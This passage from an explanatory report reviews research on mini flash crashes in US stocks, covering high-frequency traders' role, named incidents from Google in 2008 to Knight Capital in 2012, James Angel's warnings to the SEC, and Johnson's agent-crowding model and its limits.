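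Golub and colleagues, however, reported that in 2008 and 2010 spreads were stable for the full minute before a small crash and widened only afterwards. Both findings could be correct, since a busy share's spread may change 400 times in much less than a minute, and averaging could hide a very late widening. If that is the explanation, only a program could react to the warning in time.

The effects of a small crash on the order book are clearer. The table gives Golub and colleagues' averages for the minute before and the minute after an event.

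| Measure | Minute before | Minute after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across all exchanges | 0.24% | 0.58% |
| Spread on the exchange with the crash | 0.46% | 1.32% |
| Shares at the best bid, all exchanges | 1,575 | 1,272 |
| Shares at the best offer, all exchanges | 1,323 | 1,210 |
| Shares at the best bid, exchange with the crash | 1,197 | 870 |
| Shares at the best offer, exchange with the crash | 992 | 991 |

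An event that lasted less than half a second thus left the share more expensive to trade for at least a minute, which fits Henrichs and colleagues' explanation of why small crashes cluster. The best bid for a share is normally lower than the best offer, but in about 8% of quotes before a crash it was equal or higher because prices on different exchanges were out of sync. This proportion rose to 24% immediately after a crash and fell back to 8% within a minute.

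Golub and colleagues also looked for signs that quotes had vanished just before traders could reach them. In 38% of events, no trade took place at the best quotes shown on the public feed. They infer that the traders behind those quotes cancelled them faster than the feed could report it. A statistical model linked these cases to faster and smaller crashes, but it predicted the cases poorly, with a precision of 55%. An SEC official had said in 2011 that sudden withdrawals by market makers were not generally the cause of such events. The two claims do not directly conflict, because quotes can disappear in many small crashes without causing them.

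### How well prices recovered

Early descriptions of small crashes, including Nanex's own examples, emphasise how the price goes straight back to where it was. That is true of many events but not of most. Braun and colleagues measured the recovery over the next 100 trades with a simple ratio:

recovery = (price after the *n*th trade − price at the extreme) ÷ (price at the start − price at the extreme)

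A ratio of zero means the price has not recovered at all, and a ratio of one means it has recovered fully. If a share falls from $50.00 to $49.00 and the tenth trade afterwards is at $49.80, the ratio after ten trades is 0.8.

About a quarter of the events had almost recovered after a single trade. More recovered as trading went on, but fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades. About 30% recovered less than a fifth of the move, and that proportion stopped falling after about 30 trades. In about 2% of cases, a crash led straight into a further fall, which Braun and colleagues compare to an aftershock.

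Braun and colleagues find the quick recoveries surprising, because a large market order usually has a lasting effect on the price. Other traders suspect that the sender knows something and adjust their own offers. An immediate rebound suggests that nobody suspected this, which fits the idea of an accident in a thin order book. Braun and colleagues apply that description to flash crashes generally, but it fits badly with the 30% that hardly recovered. Some of those may have been ordinary but very fast falls, which the Nanex definition does not exclude. A busy share can also trade a hundred times in less than a minute, so some prices may have recovered later.

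Henrichs and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in 2014 and 2021. After 50 to 100 trades, it was usually clear whether a price would recover almost completely or only in part. The main difference was that spikes recovered less than crashes in 2021. They suggest that investors were optimistic that year and willing to keep trading at higher prices. But nearly a third of that year's events came from the short squeeze in American Airlines shares, which might explain the difference better than general optimism does.

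### Which traders were involved

Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency traders because the crashes are so fast and ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders themselves. They call this speculation, and they could not test it because the public feed they used does not include traders' identities.

Researchers have tested it with a dataset that the Nasdaq exchange gives to academics. It covers 120 shares and shows, for each trade on Nasdaq, whether a high-frequency trader demanded liquidity, by sending an order that traded at once, or supplied it, with an order already waiting in the book. Nasdaq identified 26 firms as high-frequency traders. It left out large firms such as brokers with fast trading desks, because it could not separate their high-frequency trading from their other business. The dataset also covers only trades on Nasdaq, which had about 36% of all trades in the shares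 that Desagre and colleagues studied.

A team led by Brogaard used this dataset in 2018 to study the 40 largest companies. The team took the most extreme 0.1% of price changes over ten-second intervals, instead of using the Nanex rule, and found about 45,200 such moves in 2008 and 2009. According to Laly and Petitjean, high-frequency traders generally supplied liquidity during these moves, buying when others were selling, and there was no evidence that these traders caused the moves. But this held only when one share moved on its own; when several shares made extreme moves at the same time, high-frequency traders demanded more liquidity than they supplied.

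Desagre and colleagues object to how the Brogaard team measured price moves. A fixed ten-second interval rarely starts at the top of a crash and ends at the bottom. If a price collapses and recovers halfway within the interval, traders who bought during the rebound appear to have bought during the crash. If fast traders were among them, they would look more helpful than they were.

Their own study used the same flags but followed each of its 510 events from the first tick to the last. High-frequency traders took part in an average of 62% of Nasdaq trades during small crashes, compared with 18% in the average 1.5-second interval. The 18% is misleadingly low because many of those intervals had no Nasdaq trades. Participation was highest in large companies, at 66%, and lowest in small ones, at 39%.

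In a July 2019 draft, Desagre and colleagues called the behaviour of high-frequency traders during the crashes "virtuous", meaning that on balance these traders traded against the move. By December the researchers called it "ambiguous". A simple comparison of buying and selling showed that high-frequency traders made extreme moves worse and that slower traders helped prices to recover. A regression, which allows for other factors, showed instead that high-frequency traders demanded less liquidity on average during extreme moves, although they demanded more in small companies' shares. The level of high-frequency trading in one interval was also by far the best predictor of a small crash in the next. These traders may set off crashes, but it is equally possible that the same busy conditions attract fast traders and produce crashes.

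The published version, *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025), uses a new method that identifies events from sequences of ticks instead of fixed intervals. It reports no evidence that high-frequency traders trigger the shocks, but finds that they worsen shocks already under way by trading in the same direction. Desagre and colleagues warn regulators that the result depends heavily on how researchers identify the events. The warning deserves attention because three versions of the project produced three different summaries.

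Studies of other countries cover slower events and are more critical of fast traders. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes*, by Bellia and colleagues, examines French shares in 2013. According to Desagre and colleagues' summary of an early version, it covers 65 crashes lasting about 12 minutes on average, and high-frequency traders started about 70% of them. These traders consumed liquidity even when the exchange was rewarding them for supplying it, and slower traders bought at the lower prices.

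The FCA studied Britain's 350 largest listed companies and found that the trading firms that seemed to drive the price moves were mostly "hybrid" ones, which mainly trade for clients but may use technology like that of high-frequency traders. *FCA says HFT firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes*, Barnes's news report on the study, adds that high-frequency traders also made the moves worse and profited from them. Hybrid firms are a problem for all of these studies because a trade recorded under the firm's name may have come from a client's order. In the Nasdaq data, such a firm would probably count as a slow trader.

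There is fair evidence that fast traders often push a price further in the direction it is already going, but researchers agree much less on whether they start the move. The main exception to the first finding is the Brogaard team's result for single shares, which comes from the method that Desagre and colleagues criticise.

### How the mechanism compares with 6 May 2010

In both the small crashes and the crash of 6 May, an aggressive order met too few opposing orders. On 6 May, the mutual fund's program sold without regard to price while bids were running out. In a typical small crash, a trader sends a sweep order with a limit far below the best bid, and the book on one exchange can't absorb it. The fund's sale was worth about 400 times as much as the trades in the Goldman Sachs crash, but an order's effect depends on its size relative to the depth of the book.

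Sweep orders played a part in both the small crashes and the 6 May crash. Golub and colleagues report Wood, Upson and McInish's finding that sweeps made up 32% of the volume during the 6 May crash but accounted for more than half of the variation in price. Traders used more of them as liquidity fell, which sped up the fall in prices and later the recovery. Sweeps were probably as much a response to thin markets that day as a cause of trouble, because a trader who sees offers disappearing has good reason to use the fastest order available.

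The small crashes differed from the 6 May crash mainly in how far the shortage of buyers spread. In many small crashes it was confined to one exchange, so the price could recover as soon as somebody traded elsewhere. On 6 May it spread across the market, because the automatic pauses at many trading firms reacted to the same fall in prices at about the same time. The small crashes show no sign of this kind of withdrawal. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, they "only directly affect single stocks and not whole markets".

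In Braun and colleagues' data, about 9% of the seconds with at least one event had more than one. The largest group was eight crashes at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008. They affected six energy companies, and three were in Valero shares on three different exchanges. One trader selling a basket of energy shares could have produced this pattern, though Braun and colleagues do not say what did. The group was still far smaller than the 6 May crash, which hit hundreds of securities. Braun and colleagues regard such groups as a minor feature of 2007 and 2008, but cite other research in which sharp moves in many shares at once became more important in later years.

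The Brogaard team's findings about fast traders make these exceptions important. If these traders supply liquidity when one share moves but demand it when many do, a record made up almost entirely of single-share events would make them look safer than they are in a general fall. The E-mini's fall on 6 May fits this pattern. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' study, as summarised by Desagre and colleagues, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had built up as the price fell most steeply, just before the five-second halt, while traditional market makers held on to theirs. In April 2010, someone who had studied thousands of small crashes could have learned that thin order books were dangerous, but could easily have been reassured about the fast traders whose orders filled them.

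Golub and colleagues considered extending the Order Protection Rule to the whole order book, so that a sweep could no longer pass over better bids deeper in other exchanges' books. They thought this would be a quick fix for the small crashes, but costly, complicated and perhaps impractical when traders can cancel quotes before an order arrives. It would have done little on 6 May, because at the worst moments there were hardly any better bids left to protect.

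## Named incidents that came before the large failures

Nobody published a count of small crashes before May 2010, but traders, reporters and regulators did notice individual incidents. An incident could serve as a warning only if it revealed the fault behind a later large failure and somebody able to act on it heard about it in time. The incidents before the flash crash of 6 May 2010 were better warnings of the software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in August 2012 than of the flash crash itself.

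### Sudden price collapses, 2006 to 2010

| Date | Shares | What happened to the price | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2006 | Google | Fell from $387.12 to as low as $38 after the close | Apparently a mistyped figure |
| 8 September 2008 | United Airlines | Fell more than 75%, then recovered | A newspaper mistakenly reran a 2002 story about the airline's bankruptcy |
| 30 September 2008 | Google | Fell 93% at one point | Erroneous orders from one market participant |
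| 28 April 2009 | Dendreon, a drug company | Fell 69% in less than two minutes | None established by April 2010 |
| 4 January 2010 | Rambus, a chip designer | Fell about 35% in seconds | A trader's typing error, according to Nasdaq |
| 27 April 2010 | More than 80 companies | Traded at clearly wrong prices | A botched basket trade, which buys or sells many shares together |

Gonsalves (2006) reported the 2006 fall in Google's price. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a proposal published that January, includes the 2008 Google case and the Rambus case. The other three incidents come from *Testimony of James J. Angel* (Angel, 2010), given to the Senate that December.

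Google's share price fell in 2008 in the last minutes of a fairly calm day for the stock. Prices that day ranged from $25.80 to $488.43, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nasdaq steps in after glitch pummels Google shares*. A Nasdaq spokesman blamed erroneous orders from another market, which he did not name. Nasdaq cancelled the most extreme trades and set the closing price at $400.52. Thomasson (2008) reported in *NASDAQ* that this correction moved the Nasdaq-100 index from 1,584.60 to 1,594.63, so a false price in one share had distorted the index.

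That same afternoon, shares in the chemicals company Rohm & Haas traded at $100,000. The price almost certainly came from a stub quote, since nobody would seriously ask that much. Angel notes that a Sotheby's trade also went through at $100,000 on 6 May 2010. The brewer Boston Beer fell from $56 to one cent that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010). By then, the danger of stub quotes had been visible for 19 months.

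When Dendreon's share price fell, investors who had placed stop-loss orders for protection sold at very low prices just before the share recovered, and Nasdaq let those trades stand. A year later, stop-loss orders that reached nearly empty order books produced many of the worst prices of 6 May.

These collapses showed part of what went wrong on 6 May, when an exchange's computer would trade at any price left in its book. They did not show how books across the whole market could empty at once. The 27 April incident comes closest to a warning, because it affected many companies only nine days earlier. But it started with one mistaken trade, whereas on 6 May many firms stopped trading at about the same time.

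### Programs that malfunctioned

On 14 November 2007, SmartWB, a program on Credit Suisse's own trading desk, jammed part of the New York Stock Exchange without causing any reported price collapse. The program sent out a stream of orders all day. *How a stray mouse click choked the NYSE* (Stokes, 2010) traces the jam to an untested button that a programmer had added to let traders change one of the program's settings. Each click cancelled all the waiting orders and replaced them with new ones. When a trader double-clicked, the program sent two batches of requests, and the second included requests to cancel orders that the exchange had never received.

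IEEE Spectrum's *Stock exchanges at risk from rogue trading algorithms* quotes the exchange's account of hundreds of thousands of these messages. They blocked the queue for about 975 securities, and the five trading posts that handled those securities closed 10 to 27 minutes late. Credit Suisse did not know the exchange was rejecting its messages until the exchange's regulators told it the next day. The TRADE reported that the exchange fined Credit Suisse $150,000 for failing to supervise the program's development. The fine became public only in January 2010, more than two years after the event.

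If Nanex was right that a flood of quotes delayed the exchange's data on 6 May, the Credit Suisse case foreshadowed that day by showing how one program could clog the exchange. In the official account, the crash came from a large futures sale in a thin market, which would make the resemblance mostly superficial.

The malfunctions at Infinium Capital Management, a futures trading firm, are closer to the official account. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011), one of Infinium's programs placed an order on 28 October 2009 to sell 136 Nasdaq-100 futures contracts. The program then repeatedly increased the order's size and cut its price to what buyers were bidding, so each change led to immediate sales. It sent about 55 more sell orders and changed 21 of them in the same way. It sold 6,958 contracts within seven seconds, at prices that fell about 1.6%.

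The same program had malfunctioned three weeks earlier. Infinium had verbally told its traders not to use the faulty function until the firm finished rebuilding its software, but had done nothing else to fix or disable it.

Like the mutual fund's program on 6 May, Infinium's program sold stock-index futures while prices were falling. But the fund's program was working as its owners intended, and it sold faster as other traders passed contracts among themselves. According to the press account in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), contracts changed hands 27,000 times in 14 seconds that afternoon, although net purchases were only about 200. In the official account, this feedback between firms turned a large sale into a crash. CME described no such feedback in its findings on Infinium.

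Infinium had another failure on 3 February 2010, when a new program bought crude oil futures. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) on the oil case describes 6,767 one-contract orders in about three seconds. Infinium bought 4,612 contracts, or about 4.6 million barrels, within 24 seconds of the start. The firm's procedures included six to eight weeks of tests on past data, but it had completed the final version only the night before and tested it for an hour or two.

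Two automatic limits should have stopped the program. One limited the size of any single order, but it had no effect because each order was for one contract. The other limited the total position. The program was supposed to trade an energy fund against oil, but Infinium had set it up the wrong way round. The position limit therefore had a value meant for the fund, and the oil purchases never triggered it.

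Outsiders heard about this failure too late for it to be a warning of 6 May. The first public explanation came about six months after the event, in a press report that Cayman Compass carried as *Oil trading mayhem investigation*. According to Reuters, the CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia then said that the error had tainted the market and made prices plunge. Oil did fall $5 over the two days after the error, but a burst of buying is an odd explanation for that, and the original report called it only a possible catalyst.

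Another such case involved the E-mini, the contract at the centre of the 6 May crash. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* against Blue Fire Capital, the firm's system malfunctioned for about two seconds on 13 January 2010, entering more than 300 orders to buy a total of about 290,000 contracts and nearly 300 orders to sell. The buy orders covered almost four times as many contracts as the fund set out to sell in May. The exchange's panel published its findings in October 2012. The exchange therefore had a good deal of evidence about faulty programs in the months before the Flash Crash, almost none of which was public.

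### The SEC's reading of the incidents in January 2010

In January 2010 the SEC proposed making brokers check orders for errors and against credit limits before sending them to an exchange. To show the need for this, it cited the falls in Google and Rambus and two cases that had cost brokers money. Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss in September 2009 after a client firm far exceeded its credit limits and kept trading for the rest of the day despite alerts from the exchange. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan offered 610,000 shares at one yen each instead of one share at 610,000 yen. The exchange's rules prevented Mizuho from canceling the trade.

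The SEC also had figures showing that Nasdaq granted about 4,000 requests to cancel erroneous trades in 2008 and about 1,600 in 2009. This decline is consistent with the fall in small crashes in the Nanex catalogue. The SEC still concluded that errors were becoming more dangerous because trading was faster and more automated, and wrote that it wanted to prevent "potentially more severe, widespread incidents".

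It gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

This was a sensible lesson from the incidents, but the check on orders would probably not have stopped the fund's program on 6 May, because the fund meant to place those orders. The proposal was aimed at firms that lose control of their own software, as Knight Capital did two and a half years later.

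### James Angel's letters to the SEC

Angel, the finance professor, warned more directly of an event like the 6 May crash. The appendix to his Senate testimony reproduces passages from five submissions to the SEC: three comments dated 5 May, 19 June and 21 September 2009, a study he wrote with two former SEC chief economists, Lawrence Harris and Chester Spatt, and a letter dated 30 April 2010, six days before the crash.

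Angel started from a small incident, the fall in Dendreon's price. His first comment listed several possible causes, including a typing error, a faulty program, two programs reacting to each other, deliberate manipulation and a thin market. He argued that the cause mattered less than the lack of a "shock absorber", an automatic way to pause trading or limit price moves. Without one, he wrote, there would be "more Dendreons". By September 2009 he was comparing the SEC's response to how FEMA had treated warnings about New Orleans before it flooded.

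The study by Angel, Harris and Spatt described how a single error could become a general crash. A large broker's system might send erroneous sell orders in many shares, and the falling prices would then set off stop-loss orders, forced sales by investors who had borrowed money, and sales by funds that hedge options. Exchange staff would need minutes to react. The study also noted that American exchanges had no automatic way to halt trading. As far as the three knew, staff would have to start the halts introduced after the 1987 crash by hand, and those halts depended solely on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, so severe falls in other shares would not trigger them.

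Angel wrote in the letter of 30 April that a runaway program at a large firm could set off selling across several kinds of asset and cause billions of dollars in losses. He cited Dendreon and the 27 April basket trade as examples of what could go wrong, and asked for an automatic trading halt in anything that fell 10% in a short time.

Much of this matches 6 May, when a single firm's selling program helped set off sales in several markets, stop-loss orders deepened the falls, and exchanges cancelled trades afterwards. But Angel expected the trigger to be an error or sabotage, and official investigators found neither. He also had not predicted the date. He had been sending the same message for a year, so it was a coincidence that his last letter came six days before the crash, although Financial Times reporters emphasized the timing in an article he attached to his testimony.

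His letters are still the best evidence that a person could reason from the small incidents to the large one. He did this without a count of small crashes, by asking what would happen if the same failure hit many shares at once. He had some stake in the subject, since he had chaired Nasdaq's economic advisory board and sat on the board of another exchange, Direct Edge. But the letters were public before the crash, so he could not have improved them afterwards.

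Angel also gave the senators examples of earlier large breakdowns. In August 1919 share prices broke sharply and recovered while the ticker tape, which reported trades to the public, ran far behind. The tape ran hours late in 1929, and in the crash of October 1987 the printers for order tickets jammed on the New York exchange's floor. These cases suggest that information often arrives late during heavy selling, with or without fast trading programs. The trading halts introduced after 1987 were also poorly suited to the crash of 6 May. Angel pointed out that if prices had fallen a little further and a few minutes earlier that day, trading would have stopped for an hour, which he feared would have caused more panic than the crash itself.

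### Nucor, Progress Energy and BATS

Individual stocks continued to collapse after May 2010. On 14 September, shares of the steel company Nucor fell from $35.71 to one cent after a trader sent a large sell order with no price limit to a small exchange run by the Chicago Board Options Exchange. Fortune's *Nucor's single stock flash crash* (2010) explains that the exchange sent parts of the order to other markets, and the rest then used up every bid on the exchange itself. The exchange cancelled the erroneous trades. Its chief executive said that exchanges had often cancelled such trades before May 2010 and that a single one was "statistically insignificant", according to a press article reprinted in Lode's *More manipulation of the markets by dark fibre and high frequency trading* (2010).

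Shares in Progress Energy, an electricity company, fell from $44.57 to $4.57 on 27 September 2010. The exchanges told the company that a trader had entered a mistaken sell order. The low price is the starting price with a 4 missing, which would fit a typing error, but the company's finance chief, Mark Mulhern, said weeks later that he still did not know the cause. Mulhern said that the new single-stock circuit breaker halted trading on the New York Stock Exchange, but that the price kept falling on Nasdaq before the other exchanges could stop. The exchanges voided dozens of trades.

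Both cases were failures of single order books, like Google's in 2008. Progress Energy also revealed that a halt did not reach every exchange quickly enough. That mattered for the design of safeguards but was unrelated to what went wrong at Knight.

The listing of BATS, a company that ran stock exchanges, had more in common with Knight's failure. On 23 March 2012 BATS tried to list its shares on its own exchange. A software fault disrupted the opening, the shares traded for less than a cent, and the company withdrew the listing the same day. CNNMoney (2013) groups this with the troubled debut of Facebook's shares later in 2012. BATS's software failed the first time it handled a new kind of live trading, as Infinium's oil program had, and Knight's failure four months later also came on the first day of a new trading program. The faults themselves were unrelated, and BATS's was in an exchange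 rather than a broker.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled roughly 10% of trading in listed American shares. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg was supposed to stop sending the smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its computers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed shares elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

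In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to orders, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders to the exchanges because it received no signal that the customer's order was already filled.

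Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Staff searched for the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks, sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

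The later of Knight's own two warnings came that morning, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", starting about an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in time.

The earlier incident, in October 2011, is a clearer example of a small failure that Knight Capital learned too little from. After a weekend test of its backup systems, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and its program posted quotes based on false prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting the program to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding the test data to a checklist.

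These steps dealt with the test data. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system before they reached the market. The 2011 incident showed that the firm lacked a general check of this kind, which could have limited the damage in 2012, although it did not reveal the forgotten Power Peg code. The SEC made this judgement with hindsight and in support of its own rule, but the facts about Knight's response are specific enough to support it.

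Knight had protection against the sort of order that appears to have hit Progress Energy. SMARS limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best bid or offer. This could not stop millions of orders at ordinary prices, and it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including those 212. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Infinium's position limit had also failed, because it was set to the wrong value.

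The Credit Suisse and Infinium incidents had already shown nearly everything that went wrong at Knight: untested changes, limits that did not take effect, and staff who did not notice or understand what their program was doing. The SEC had used this kind of failure as a worked example, then adopted a binding rule to address it in November 2010. Knight's managers reviewed their controls under the rule and decided that the controls complied. The SEC (2013) later announced its first enforcement action under the rule, against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle. Regulators had understood the warning and acted on it, but Knight did not fix the fault in its own systems.

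### Anadarko and August 2015

On 17 May 2013, shares of Anadarko Petroleum, an oil company worth about $45 billion, fell 99% in the last minute of trading. Financial Advisor reported that the exchanges later voided most of the trades, without giving a cause. A week later, shares of two electricity companies, American Electric Power and NextEra Energy, fell at least 54%. This time the New York Stock Exchange's owner let the trades stand but left them out of its record of the day's lows.

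Anadarko's crash came after Knight's failure, so it could only have warned of later failures. In December 2010 Angel had told the Senate that safeguards must also work at the open and the close, when order books are often in flux, and Anadarko's fall in the final minute was the kind of case he was worried about. But so many small crashes happened around this time that it is hard to single one out as a signal. In early 2013 traders told CNNMoney that they saw at least a dozen a day, including a 9% drop in less than two seconds in U.S. Silica, a mining company.

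On 24 August 2015 American share prices fell sharply at the open, and hundreds of automatic trading halts left some exchange-traded funds trading far below the value of the shares they held. Anadarko's earlier fall had shown that a large company's share price could still collapse within a minute, but it had not shown that halts in many shares at once could leave traders unable to price the funds that held them.

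## Whether many small crashes foretell a large one: models and tests

Angel foresaw a market-wide crash by thinking through single incidents, without counting small crashes. Other researchers, chiefly the physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors, have argued that the number of small crashes was itself a warning. Johnson's group compiled the catalogue of 18,520 events with Nanex. They suspected a hidden connection between the small crashes and the collapse of banks after 2006, and they built a model of how trading programs produce such crashes.

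### The comparison with cracks in an aircraft

Johnson and colleagues linked the small crashes to the 2008 financial crisis on the basis of two observations. The ten shares with the most small crashes all belonged to financial institutions, the kind of company at the centre of the crisis. The running total of events also climbed steeply in late 2008, as the S&P 500 fell. They compared the small crashes to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage, which can appear before a piece breaks off.

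The large failure in this comparison is the financial crisis, which unfolded over years, not the crash of 6 May 2010. The comparison is also limited because cracks in a fuselage help cause the break by leaving less sound metal to carry the load, whereas a half-second fall in a bank's share price does not change the bank's loans or debts. The small crashes were therefore at most a symptom of the trouble at the banks.

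The surge in mini flash crashes came too late to be a useful early symptom. It began around the time of the Lehman bankruptcy in September 2008, more than a year after the first serious losses on mortgage debt. In the published version of the research, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) describe the link with 2008 as a correlation, a more modest claim than a hidden relationship.

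### A change in the pattern below one second

Johnson's group also claimed that the shortest events differ in kind from longer ones, citing evidence about power laws. In a power law, events twice as big are rarer by a fixed factor, such as eight, whatever size one starts from. Price changes over minutes, days and months roughly follow this pattern.

In *Brave new world*, a review for the British government's Foresight project, Johnson and Zhao tested whether small crashes and spikes also follow a power law. They used a goodness-of-fit score that is close to one when the data look like a power law. Among events lasting more than a second, crashes scored 0.974 and spikes 0.912. For shorter events, they found no evidence of a power law. The change occurred at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

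A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and Zhao concluded that humans can influence prices on timescales longer than this, but that on shorter ones programs trade only with one another. According to the group, crashes and spikes differ because most traders own shares, so they react as fast as they can to a fall and less urgently to a rise.

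The evidence for two separate regimes is weaker than it appears from the scores. The catalogue stops at 1.5 seconds, so the "long" events lasted only between 1 and 1.5 seconds. They are also few, because the number of events drops quickly with duration, and a test can rarely reject a power law on a small sample. The type of order could also explain the difference. A single large order finishes within milliseconds, while a string of orders takes longer. If short events are mostly single orders and long ones mostly strings, their sizes could differ for reasons unrelated to human reaction times.

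Even if the finding is right, it counts against using small crashes to forecast large ones. When small and large events follow one power law, as earthquakes roughly do, researchers can estimate how often large ones will occur from the number of small ones. If the pattern breaks, this extrapolation no longer works.

### The model: trading programs that crowd together

The model is a version of the El Farol puzzle, about a popular bar that is worth visiting only when most people stay at home. Short-term traders likewise do better in the minority. In Johnson and Zhao's example, a trader with 100 units of cash sees a share quoted at 10. If most others are selling, the trader buys at 9, later sells at 10, and ends up with 101. If most others are buying, the trader buys at 11, later sells at 10, and ends up with 99.

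The model has *N* agents, each representing a person or a program, and repeats these steps:

1. All agents see the same record of the last *m* price moves, with 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. If *m* is 3, the record 000 means three falls in a row.
2. Each agent holds a few strategies. A strategy is a table that gives an instruction, buy or sell, for every possible record.
3. Each agent follows whichever of its strategies has scored best lately, or sits out if none has done well enough.
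4. The price rises or falls in proportion to the number of buyers minus the number of sellers.
5. Every strategy that would have put its user in the minority gains a point and every other strategy loses one. The latest price move then joins the record.

The number of meaningfully different strategies, *S*, is 2^(*m* + 1). With a memory of two moves (*m* = 2), there are 16 possible tables, but eight are enough to represent the whole set because the others largely repeat them.

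Crowding depends on whether agents outnumber strategies. If 1,000 agents share 16 strategies, many hold the same one, and when it scores best they all buy or sell together without planning to. Johnson calls this a "cyber mob" in the University of Miami's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots that trade* (2013). If there are thousands of strategies, few agents share one, and agents who hold the opposite strategy may cancel out those who do.

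Johnson and colleagues measure the effect with the standard deviation of the price change, σ, which is roughly the size of a typical move. For agents with two strategies each, their formulas can be written as follows:

- Crowded (*S* smaller than *N*): σ is at least *N* ÷ √(3*S*) × √(1 − 1/*S*²), and at most 1.41 times that.
- Uncrowded (*S* larger than *N*): σ is about √*N* × √(1 − *N*/*S*).

With 1,000 agents and a memory of three moves, *S* is 16. The first formula gives 1,000 ÷ √48, or 144.3, which the last factor reduces to 144. With a memory of 12 moves, *S* is 8,192, and the second formula gives 31.6 × 0.937, or about 30. If each agent tossed a coin instead, the result would be 31.6, so agents with a long memory behave almost as if they were independent.

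| Memory (*m*) | Strategies (*S*) | Agents per strategy | Typical price move (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 62.5 | 144 to 204 |
| 6 | 128 | 7.8 | 51 to 72 |
| 8 | 512 | 2.0 | 26 to 36 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 12 | 8,192 | 0.1 | 30 |

Johnson and colleagues argue that the fastest programs have to be simple and use little past information, so *m* is small and crowding is severe below one second. That would explain why short events are so common. The formulas also give a sudden jump in σ when strategies become scarcer than agents. With a memory of nine moves, opposing strategies nearly cancel out and the typical move is only about 5. With a memory of eight, it is 26 to 36, which is still only about what agents choosing at random would produce. Much larger moves require many agents per strategy, and σ grows steadily towards them, by a factor of about 1.4 each time the memory shortens by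 one move.

The model also generates individual crashes. Suppose the strategies for selling after three falls in a row (000) have built up high scores. When that pattern occurs, the crowd sells, the price falls again, and the record is still 000, so the crowd sells again. Those strategies lose a point each time for selling with the majority, and the crash ends when their advantage is used up. An advantage of 20 points would last 20 steps, or 40 milliseconds if a step takes two milliseconds. The price then rebounds if the strategies for buying after three rises have a similar advantage.

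In principle, someone who could estimate the scores could predict how long a small crash would last, or even prevent it by adding a few agents with opposing strategies. Johnson and colleagues left testing such predictions to future work.

### What the model leaves out

Johnson and Zhao call the model deliberately oversimplified. All its agents act on the ticks of a single clock, while real orders arrive at irregular times, and it includes no outside news. Nobody has measured *N* or *m* for a real market. The group chose the crowded version for short time scales because it seemed plausible, then noted that the output resembled the data. This resemblance shows that crowding could produce small crashes, but doesn't establish that it caused the ones in the data.

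More seriously, the model ignores changes in the order book. Johnson and Zhao set market depth, meaning how far a given imbalance between buyers and sellers moves the price, to one throughout. Yet Henrichs and colleagues found that a shortage of liquidity was the dominant factor in small crashes, and vanishing bids were central to the 6 May crash. In Braun and colleagues' data, a single step in the best quote was often enough to make a small crash, without any crowd of traders.

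The model also covers only one company's shares, so a fall cannot spread from one company to another, or from futures to shares. It therefore cannot show how small crashes would lead to a market-wide one.

The model also leaves out delays in market data. *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) examines half a second of trading in Suncor, a Canadian energy company. Reports of some trades reached the public feed late and in three bunches. The price changed its behavior a few milliseconds after each bunch, and after the third it collapsed. Johnson suggests that programs relying on the slower feed mistook each bunch for a burst of activity. Nanex also blamed delayed data for the 6 May crash, so the two crashes might share a cause. But the Suncor evidence covers one stock on one day, and Johnson concluded that policymakers still had no scientific understanding of how delays affect the whole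 system.

### Volatility as a common cause

Small crashes and market turmoil could occur together simply because both are common when prices are swinging widely. In *Universal Behavior of Extreme Price Movements in Stock Markets*, Fuentes, Gerig and Vicente (2009) took the standard model, in which prices move at random, and let the typical size of the moves drift slowly up and down. This change alone was enough to account for the frequency of extreme moves in data from three stock markets.

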